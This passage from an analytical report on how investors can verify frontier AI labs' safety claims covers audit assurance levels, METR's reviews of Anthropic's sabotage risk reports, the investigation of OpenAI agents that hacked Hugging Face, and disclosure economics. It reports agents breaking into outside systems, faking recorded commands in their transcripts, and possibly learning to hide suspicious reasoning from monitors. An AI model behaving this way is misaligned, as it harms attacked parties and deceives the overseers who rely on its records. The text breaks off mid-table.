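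An attestation also differs from advice. An adviser helps the lab improve, while an auditor tells outsiders whether the lab's claim is true. Someone who helped design a safety test has a reason to think it is a good one. The two jobs are easy to mix. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings about the attack and to help identify improvements. Validation is close to attestation, but helping to identify improvements is advice. An investor would want a signed statement of what the advisers validated and on what evidence.

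### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence outsiders can place in an audit's conclusions. The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the lab, so an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it can find | What it can still miss |
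|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the lab's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; safety documents; samples of logs and training data; past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
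| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about all models, including training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

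They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. A lab might count as leading, for example, if within the past year it had produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They don't assign the two highest levels to anyone yet, but they suggest that governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

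An AAL-1 auditor in the example would run its own test for biological weapons and might well discover that the best-selling model was dangerous. But it would largely rely on the lab's description of its own testing, so it could easily miss the bug. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the lab's tests and would have a good chance of finding the bug.

Even an AAL-2 audit might not reveal the failure if the lab's executives had decided to hide it, because AAL-2 auditors assume that the lab isn't actively deceiving them. This is a serious limitation for investors, because a lab that wants $10 billion has a strong motive to deceive. An AAL-2 audit is still useful against carelessness and wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud.

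Auditor requirements also rise with the level. One small team can do an AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 requires an accredited lead auditor, who may hire specialists in fields such as biology. At AAL-3, an oversight body would read the unredacted reports, and someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the largest amount is tiny compared with a lab's funding round, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Auditors with the right skills are scarce, and they can't do an audit unless the lab gives them access.

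When the proposal appeared in January 2026, outside assessors had already done some work at AAL-1. Its authors expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if labs and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if major investment began soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, which would presumably get more work if labs adopted the proposal.

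### How much access labs want to give

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, has a narrower idea of what outsiders should do. In its 2025 report, it said that third-party assessments can complement a lab's internal safety work but don't replace it, and it left broader auditing out of the report's scope. It described three uses for outside assessors: checking the lab's own tests, trying different methods (including attacks on the safeguards), and supplying expertise the lab lacks, which is much closer to advice than to an audit.

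In the lightest kind of check, an assessor reads the lab's documents and judges whether its conclusions follow from them. The Forum admits that documents show what the lab intended to build rather than how the safeguards work in practice.

Labs and auditors disagree most about access. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum access they need. Brundage and colleagues want samples of the training data at AAL-2 and all of it at AAL-3, along with full access to the models. They also want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails, to show how dangerous a model could be if the guardrails failed. The Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful".

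The Forum's rule makes sense for a narrow job such as rerunning a test for biological weapons, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. But much depends on who decides what an assessor needs. If the lab decides, the one with the broken test could sincerely believe that a summary of the results was enough, and the auditor would never see the logs.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to bring labs and outside evaluators closer together. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, part of a project supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier labs. They argue that nobody has properly mapped the security risks of outside access, so labs restrict access and evaluators can't do their jobs.

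The framework separates six types of access, ranging from querying a model to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. It rates the security risks of each type and matches them with safeguards. A lab that used this approach could give an evaluator generous access to test data while restricting access to the weights. Its main limitation is that it covers evaluations of models rather than audits of whole companies, so it doesn't settle who should be able to read a lab's internal messages or incident files. It is also only a proposal, and labs are free to ignore it.

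### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has reviewed several of Anthropic's internal risk assessments, including the text that Anthropic withheld from the public. These reviews are some of the best available examples of an outsider checking confidential safety evidence.

In the 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. Anthropic released it with METR's review and an internal one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on 20 August and ended in late October. METR read the report with and without its redactions.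 It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company knew of no reason why the model's test results would be especially misleading.

One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be doubtful. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone. But a reader of the public report could not have asked for those details, and a reviewer who accepted the first answer would have approved a claim that was probably wrong.

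METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also wanted to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is a very small check on a company of that size.

The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft on 11 February, METR sent back its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points.

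METR judged the redactions in that report as well as its arguments. It asked what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the hidden text affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property and the fifth as public safety. METR thought that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although the text was commercially sensitive, and it would have added "operational security" to the label on the fifth.

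METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. This review largely solves the problem with redactions under California's SB 53, where the public has only the lab's word that the hidden text deserves protection. But METR checked only the passages Anthropic had removed from the report, not whether Anthropic should have published the other things it told METR privately.

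METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it found some of the evidence weak. Anthropic's case that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months. Five had originally said it was likely or already possible, but changed their answers when someone followed up. METR found this in a document Anthropic had already published, so a diligent investor could have found it too.

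Anthropic told METR privately that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that some experiments on the model's ability to do harmful work unnoticed had methodological problems. METR included both facts in its published review, without which an investor could not have found out about the scan failure. The facts are mildly embarrassing but would be of little use to a competitor, which suggests that a confidential review can reveal more than the lab's own report without giving away secrets.

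Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and to veto it, though METR hopes to limit labs' control to redactions in future reviews. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. But because Anthropic had a veto, investors might never have heard about a much harsher review.

Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's criticisms, which let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. This improved the report, but it meant that METR was partly acting as an adviser. An investor who saw only the final review would have thought Anthropic's original reasoning was stronger than it was. METR addressed this by publishing both versions of its review (METR 2026). It did the same in May when it reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risks from AI that automates research.

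These reviews don't fit neatly into the four assurance levels. METR read unredacted documents, which is typical of AAL-2, but the Opus 4.6 review took only about three weeks and relied heavily on what Anthropic said. METR used results from its own tests of the model rather than rerunning Anthropic's. Overall, the review was probably closer to AAL-1.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

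OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. They found gaps in the data and returned for two more visits in August, bringing the total to six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. That alone is more than the lowest estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so the estimates may be too low for an investigation that has to process this much data.

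OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. To check how complete the set of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This technique is useful for any audit because it tests the lab's selection of evidence.

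Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of those involved in the incident. METR says the agents were often unreliable, made mistakes that took a while to notice, and probably made others that nobody caught. METR doesn't suggest that the model protected OpenAI, but future investigators would be wise to check their results with a different company's model.

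They also couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had argued that investigators need to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but the agreed scope didn't cover what in training had caused the behaviour.

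The review's scope is its biggest limitation for investors. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July. The report itself gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to cover seven questions about what the agents did and why, and to leave out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. Investors would care most about the omitted questions, because the answers affect how likely another attack is.

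OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, unless the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is valuable because readers can't see the missing text, but can learn from investigators who have seen it that the omissions don't change the conclusions.

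The report also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and a commenter there accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism of the scope seems fair, but OpenAI extended the visits and gave the investigators more data when they asked for it, and METR praised its openness. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

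### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The investigators at OpenAI arrived more than two weeks after the attack and had to reconstruct it from records, whereas an embedded evaluator would already have been in the building. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported.

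An evaluator with continuing access could read an incident file as events unfolded and see any cases the lab left out of a published list like OpenAI's. Continuing access would also make it harder for a lab to tidy up before a scheduled audit.

Working inside a lab doesn't automatically give an evaluator much power. To reach AAL-3, an evaluator would need funding from a source other than the lab and the right to examine any system or decision. People who work beside a lab's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. Investors would gain little from an evaluator who could report problems only to the lab's managers, except perhaps indirectly, if the managers behaved better because someone was watching.

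Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The term "external auditor" could mean anything from a few weeks of AAL-1 testing to years of AAL-3 monitoring, so investors should ask a lab which kind it has hired. The accord is unenforceable but may have an indirect legal effect, because a lab that falsely tells investors an external auditor checks its safety controls could face a claim under Rule 10b-5.

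### What cryptography can prove

Cryptography can do some of the checking, so the two sides need less trust in each other. A cryptographic commitment lets a lab commit to the contents of a file today without showing the file to anyone. The lab runs the file through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file that produces the same string.

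A lab would normally combine the file m with a long random number r and publish the hash of the two, c = H(r, m). Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file, such as "the model failed", hash the guess, and check whether it matched the published hash.

Suppose a lab publishes a string like this for its incident log every month. A year later it gives an auditor the log and the random number, and the auditor recalculates the string. If it matches, nobody has edited the log since. This would stop a lab from quietly rewriting its history before a funding round. It wouldn't show that the log was accurate or complete, because a false record also produces a valid string. In the Hugging Face records, for example, METR found that agents had faked some of the recorded commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. A string published after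 the faking would still have matched those transcripts.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program it ran. An auditor could therefore put secret test questions into the enclave, the lab could put in its secret model, and both would get the score without seeing what the other had supplied. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the privacy group OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

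An enclave can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the questions were good or that the lab has no other models. The auditor would also need a separate way to confirm that customers use the model the auditor tested. The enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it, which is why AAL-4 would include destroying some chips to check for tampering. Cryptography is therefore most useful for questions with exact answers, such as whether a file has changed, and less useful for judging whether a lab takes safety seriously.

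### The auditor as a possible leak

An auditor that can read everything is a tempting target for thieves and a possible source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn how to get past its safeguards. The auditor could expose information by accident or lose its passwords to a hacker. Revoking access is simple but probably easy to forget, so the auditor could also keep its access after the work is over.

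They recommend ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date, and assign responsibility for each safeguard to the lab, the evaluator or both. Brundage and colleagues add financial liability for breaches and professional penalties for auditors who mishandle secrets. Once auditors need accreditation to work, the penalties could be a strong deterrent, since an auditor who lost accreditation would lose its livelihood, while a venture fund that leaks a memo faces no comparable threat.

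An audit also has far fewer readers than a funding round. Three people examined OpenAI's records, so at the invented 1% risk per reader, the chance of a leak would be about 3%. But small groups tend to grow. Anthropic at first allowed only a small team within METR to see its pilot report, but later let METR share information about the report with the rest of METR's core staff.

An auditor that works for several labs could reveal one lab's secrets to another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and gave it non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to The Decoder. METR doesn't sell a competing model, so it has less use for these secrets than Google would. The greater danger is that an employee who has seen four labs' methods takes a job at one of them.

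Barring auditors from working for a lab during a cooling-off period after they stop auditing would reduce this danger. But some of the few qualified people might not become auditors if they had to give up a lab salary for a year or two afterwards. The same shortage makes it hard to exclude people who have recently left a lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties.

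Secrets can also leak from the auditor to the lab. If a lab sees the auditor's private test questions, it can train its next model to answer them well, which makes the test worthless for later audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the lab from watching or influencing the auditor's work.

A lab can limit the damage from any one leak by splitting the audit among specialists. One might see the biological weapons test, another the defences around the weights, and a third the incident log. None of them could then reveal very much, but they also wouldn't notice if the incident log described an attack that the defences were supposed to prevent. At least one lead auditor therefore has to see enough of all three to compare them.

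## What investors can learn from silence, redactions and summaries

Investors rarely read a full audit of a lab. They usually have a short summary, a redacted document or nothing, and they have to guess what was left out. A silent lab may be hiding a serious problem or protecting a good idea, and an investor can sometimes estimate which is more likely.

### Why investors would distrust silence if disclosure were free

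Suppose several labs each know exactly how good their own safety work is and can prove it without losing anything. If they all stay silent, investors will value them all as average. This undervalues the best lab, so it publishes its results. The average quality of the remaining silent labs then falls, which gives the next-best lab a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process "unravelling". Under these conditions, an investor could safely assume the worst about any lab that stayed silent.

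Companies often keep quiet, and investors don't assume the worst about all of them. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia explained this with a model in which disclosure has a cost, such as the profit a company loses when a rival reads what it told investors. As Zhu explains in the slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, investors then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing.

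### Which labs stay silent

A simplified version of Verrecchia's model, with invented numbers, shows how the cost of disclosure matters. The quality of a lab's safety work is v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and labs are spread evenly along the scale. Investors who know v value the lab at v. Disclosure costs the lab c, which is on the same scale and is at most 0.5.

Labs above some threshold t disclose, and the rest stay silent. The silent labs lie evenly between 0 and t, so their average quality is t/2, and investors value each of them at that. A lab that discloses ends up with v − c. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

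t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and investors value every silent lab at 0.2. A lab with a quality of 0.5 gets 0.3 if it discloses, so it does. A lab at 0.35 would get only 0.15, so it stays silent, although its safety work is much better than investors assume.

Now suppose an auditor can attest to a lab's quality without revealing its methods, which cuts c to 0.05. The threshold falls to 0.1, and investors value the remaining silent labs at 0.05. Far fewer labs stay silent, and their silence gives investors much stronger evidence of low quality.

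Cheaper disclosure helps some labs and hurts others. A lab at 0.3 now discloses and gets 0.25, up from the 0.2 it got for staying silent. But every lab below 0.25 does worse, because it can no longer hide among better ones. A lab at 0.15, for example, now discloses and gets 0.1, since silence would leave it with even less. A quarter of the labs in this example would therefore have a selfish reason to oppose cheap attestations. They could object that disclosure would help rivals and attackers, just as a lab with real secrets would.

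### Where the model fails for AI labs

The model assumes, as Zhu acknowledges, that every company loses the same amount by disclosing, whatever it discloses. This is false for AI labs. A lab that has invented a much better way of testing models may lose more by explaining its results than a lab that uses standard tests. If so, some of the best labs will stay silent along with the worst, and investors should be less suspicious of silence than the formula implies.

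The model also assumes that each lab knows its own quality, but a real lab may not have run the test. If investors can't tell whether a result exists, a lab with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test, and a lab that fears a bad result has a reason not to run it. Because of California's SB 53, investors at least know that the largest developers should have some assessment of catastrophic risk for each new AI model.

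The model also treats safety as a single number that a lab either reveals or withholds. A real lab can run 50 safety tests and publish only the 10 with the best results, and an investor who treats those 10 as full disclosure will overrate the lab.

Investors may also fail to punish silence. The most sought-after labs have had more willing investors than they needed, and OpenAI was able to ask some of its investors not to invest in its rivals. An investor who worries about losing a place in a funding round may not insist on seeing an incident log, and some investors may care much more about growth than about safety.

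Under *Macquarie*, silence is legally safer than a half-truth, so private labs have another innocent reason to keep quiet. Even a lab with decent but mixed results might say nothing.

An investor can still learn from a lab's silence, especially when the lab almost certainly has the information and other labs have published the same kind. If a lab won't say whether any outside team has tried to break into its systems in the past year, the reason is more likely a bad answer than a trade secret. An investor can infer much less from a lab's refusal to explain how it elicits dangerous capabilities from a model.

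### How investors have treated redactions

The best evidence on how investors react to missing information comes from the contracts that companies file when they go public. Companies often black out details such as prices, technical specifications and deadlines. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that listed in the United States between 1996 and 2011. About 40% of them redacted at least one important contract. These companies tended to be younger, spend more on research, have venture capital backing and face more competition. AI labs broadly fit the same description.

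The researchers looked at how far each company's share price rose on its first day of trading. A large rise suggests that the company sold its shares too cheaply, so economists call it "underpricing". The average rise was about 21%. The researchers estimated that it was about seven percentage points higher for companies that redacted information than for similar companies that didn't. On Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering, seven points would be about $5.7 billion, though the estimate comes from very different companies and may not apply closely to Anthropic.

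The redacting companies' share prices also moved more for company-specific reasons. This difference lasted three years and disappeared by the fourth, presumably because investors had by then seen how the businesses were doing.

But the companies usually seem to have had something worth protecting. In the three years after listing, they were more profitable than others in their industries and their sales grew faster. In the journal version of the study, Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) add that existing owners sold proportionately fewer shares at the listing and sold the rest relatively slowly. Owners who knew that the redactions hid serious problems would probably have sold more quickly.

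Together, the results suggest that investors demand compensation for uncertainty even when the hidden information is innocent. An honest lab with real trade secrets would therefore benefit if someone trustworthy could confirm what its redactions contain.

The study is limited because the companies chose whether to redact, and a young company with a big research budget is hard to value even when it publishes every contract. The study adjusted for other known causes of underpricing, but such adjustments are never complete. A hidden price in a supply contract is also very different from a hidden test failure, so the good later performance of companies that hid prices is weak evidence about labs that hide test failures.

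During the study period, the SEC had to approve each redaction, so investors knew that an official had accepted the company's reasons. Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact without applying first, according to KMK Law's *Procedures for Exhibit Redactions and Confidential Treatment Extensions*. SEC staff can still ask a company to justify a redaction afterwards (Skadden, 2019), but investors now have less reason to believe that anyone outside the company has checked what was redacted.

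Investors have also paid less when a law let companies disclose less. The JOBS Act of 2012 reduced what smaller companies have to reveal when they list, mainly about executive pay. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that compared these listings with similar ones and found an extra 7% of underpricing, or about $10 million in lost proceeds per company. Thirty days later the gap had grown to almost 13%. The match with the seven points for redactions is probably a coincidence, but both studies found that investors paid less when companies disclosed less. These figures imply offerings of very roughly $140 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab raises.

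Professional analysts follow a company like Anthropic closely, but they may not be able to fill in all the gaps in its disclosures. *Nondisclosure and Analyst Behavior* (Fei, 2019) compared companies that had redacted information with matched companies that hadn't. More analysts covered the redacting companies, but their profit forecasts varied more and were less accurate. Redaction may therefore create a demand for analysis that outside analysts can't fully meet.

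A buyer who can see the hidden text may do better. In the working paper *Mandatory disclosure and acquisition*, Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that companies that redacted contracts were substantially more likely to become takeover targets. One possible explanation is that a bidder can often read the full contracts under an NDA and discover that the market has undervalued the company. A lead investor with access to a lab's full audit would have a similar advantage over the smaller investors in the same round.

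### What companies publish when secrecy gets easier

Glaeser (2018), in *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, asked how companies change their disclosures when they rely more on trade secrets. He measured this reliance from what companies wrote in their annual reports and from later lawsuits. He also used the fact that many US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, in different years. If companies in one state change their behaviour after it adopts the law while companies elsewhere don't, the law is a plausible cause.

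Companies that began to rely more on secrecy published less proprietary information and voluntarily published more of other kinds, but became less transparent overall. A lab could do the same by publishing more policies, essays and flattering scores while saying less about its incidents, and an investor who counted pages would think the lab was becoming more open.

The study can't show exactly how much of this the law caused, because states that adopted it early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected disclosure. A company's statements about trade secrets in its annual report are also only a rough sign of how much it depends on them.

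A second study, *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018), used a different legal change. Some state courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job at a rival if the employee would inevitably use the company's secrets there. Rivals that can't hire the people who know a secret have more reason to study what the company publishes. The study found that companies named fewer of their customers after their state's courts adopted the doctrine. This is fairly good evidence that companies at least sometimes withhold information because of competitors.

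The argument may be weaker for AI labs, because most are in California, where courts have rejected the doctrine and a rival can usually hire the employee. Li and colleagues also found a stronger effect among companies that depended less on outside finance. Labs depend on it heavily, so their investors may be able to get more information from them than investors in an ordinary technology company could.

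Even admitting that a secret exists may make a company more likely to be hacked. According to the American Accounting Association, a paper by Michael Ettredge, Feng Guo and Yijun Li found that companies that mentioned trade secrets in their filings were about 30% more likely to suffer a cyber-breach. If the usual risk were 2% a year, it would rise to 2.6%. The link was strongest for young companies, small companies and those in competitive industries. The link may exist partly because companies with valuable secrets are more likely both to mention them and to attract hackers. For a frontier lab, the added risk is probably small, since hackers already know that it has model weights worth stealing.

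### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Cloud computing companies have dealt with a similar problem for years. Their customers want to know that their data are safe, but a full description of the defences would help attackers. The companies usually provide a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, for which an accounting firm examines their controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A control is a rule or system that prevents or catches a problem, such as a quarterly check of who can open which files.

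A SOC 2 report covers controls for security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains a description of the system, a statement by management, the accountant's opinion and, for some engagements, the accountant's tests and their results. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of time.

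Companies usually share a SOC 2 report only with readers who have a reason to see it. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* tells customers that an independent auditor has evaluated its products for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, a page that offers OpenAI's documents to Salesforce customers, says readers must accept a confidentiality agreement that binds them and their employers before opening the documents.

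Companies can distribute a SOC 3 report freely, according to AICPA's *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023). The audit firm Schellman explains that it keeps the auditor's opinion and management's statement, shortens the description of the system, and omits the tests and their results. SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports therefore already work much like the compromise that labs and investors need, with details for readers who promise secrecy and a conclusion for everyone else.

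The details matter a lot, as a 2025 examination of METR's evaluation platform shows. METR is the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), the accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR had suitably designed its security controls as of 1 August, but it signed the opinion four and a half months later, on 16 December. Because this was a Type 1 report, the firm gave no opinion on whether the controls worked. It also didn't examine Amazon, which hosts the platform, and its conclusion assumes that Amazon applied the controls expected of it. The examination excluded the separate areas where METR's developers try out software.

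None of this is unusual, and METR describes some sensible precautions for labs' secrets, including code names and keeping information within small teams. But an investor who heard only that "METR has a SOC 2 report" would probably assume the examination was much broader. A clause in the report restricts it to readers who understand the system and its risks, although anyone can find it on METR's website.

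SOC 2 reports also have a high bar for including incidents. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) says that a company must disclose the nature, timing, extent and outcome of significant incidents during the period the report covers. An incident is significant if it resulted from ineffective controls and caused a serious failure to meet the company's commitments. Most such incidents would have required a public announcement or regulatory filing, led to sanctions, or materially affected the company's operations or reputation. An agent's harmless escape from a test environment would probably not qualify.

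SOC 2 reports are also limited in scope. The AICPA's criteria weren't designed to show whether a model can help make a biological weapon, so a lab could have a clean report and a very dangerous model. Even on security, a report on OpenAI's products may not cover the internal training systems where several of the company's incidents happened. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has begun to address this. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that an AI company's outside audits cover its training environments and data pipelines, happen at least once a year, and include major changes such as a new model architecture. It also tells them to check that someone independent has verified the fixes for earlier problems.

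A less common report, SOC for Cybersecurity, may be a better model for investors than SOC 2 or SOC 3. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it normally covers a whole organisation, and its intended readers include investors and analysts. The report also makes management responsible for controls that outside suppliers carry out, so a lab couldn't leave out its cloud provider. It covers only cybersecurity, but an audit of a lab's safety tests and incidents could follow the same form.

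### Four ways to report the same audit

An auditor could report its findings to investors in four main ways.

| Form | What an investor learns | What a rival or attacker could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the lab met the criteria | Almost nothing, unless the result concerns an unreleased model | A narrow pass looks the same as an easy one |
| Graded level | Roughly how good the lab's practices are | Very little | One grade can average away a serious weakness |
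| Summary with exceptions | What the auditor checked and where the lab fell short | Sometimes a general weakness, so it may need to wait for a fix | The investor has to trust the auditor's choice of what to include |
| Full report under an NDA | The evidence and the reasoning behind the conclusion | A lot if it leaks | Few investors can get it, and a listed lab's shareholders may be unable to trade after reading it |

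In an audit, an exception is a point on which the evidence didn't support the company's claim. The summary with exceptions seems the best choice for most investors because, unlike a single grade, it shows them the problems and lets them decide whether each one matters. A fund worried about theft will care about weak protection for the model's weights, while one worried about lawsuits may care more about a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

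Grades are still useful for comparing labs. They would have to measure safety, unlike the AALs, which measure how much confidence an audit can support. But a lab just below a grade boundary might put its effort into whatever raises its grade.

A private lab could also combine the forms in a tiered data room and publish the same summary when it lists its shares.

### What the summary should contain

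Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, along with any reservations and recommendations. They suggest the lab could publish a summary itself, with a signed statement from the auditor that it is fair. If the lab and the auditor disagree about what to redact, an arbitrator or a standard-setting body would decide.

A summary is useful to investors if it covers the following points. The examples continue the invented case of the lab whose biological weapons test skipped half its questions.

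- Scope: The auditor examined every model on sale and the company's incident log, but not a version built for one government customer.
- Dates: The evidence covers January to June, and the auditor finished work on 20 July.
- Refused access: The lab didn't let the auditor read executives' messages about the release, because it said they contained legal advice.
- Criteria: The auditor used the lab's own safety policy, and "passed" means that the model scored below the limit set there.
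- Exceptions: The biological weapons test skipped half its questions from March to May. On the full test, the best-selling model scored above the limit.
- Changes since the audit: The lab released a new model on 2 August, and the auditor hasn't tested it.
- Redactions: The lab removed two passages. One contained test questions that could help someone build a weapon. The other contained a method that the lab calls a trade secret, and the auditor agrees that a rival could use it.

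All this would fit on two pages, and nobody could use it to copy the test or build a weapon. The labs would probably object most to the list of access they refused, because it shows investors where to ask further questions. For example, an auditor who couldn't read the executives' messages couldn't rule out that they knew about the broken test before the fundraising.

The criteria matter just as much, although readers may skip them. An investor comparing two labs' summaries needs to know whether "pass" means the same thing in both.

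The list of changes would be of little use without regular updates. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public website where an oversight body shows each lab's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and updates them after important changes. They also want the final audit record to include the lab's objections, where appropriate, and the auditor's response. A fair objection, such as proof that the skipped questions were duplicates, could make an exception look much less serious to an investor.

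### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 80 out of 100 labs have sound safety practices, and that strict and lax auditors both pass 95% of those. A strict auditor also passes 30% of the unsound labs, while a lax one passes 70%. All of these figures are hypothetical, including the number of labs, which is set at 100 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound labs that pass | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
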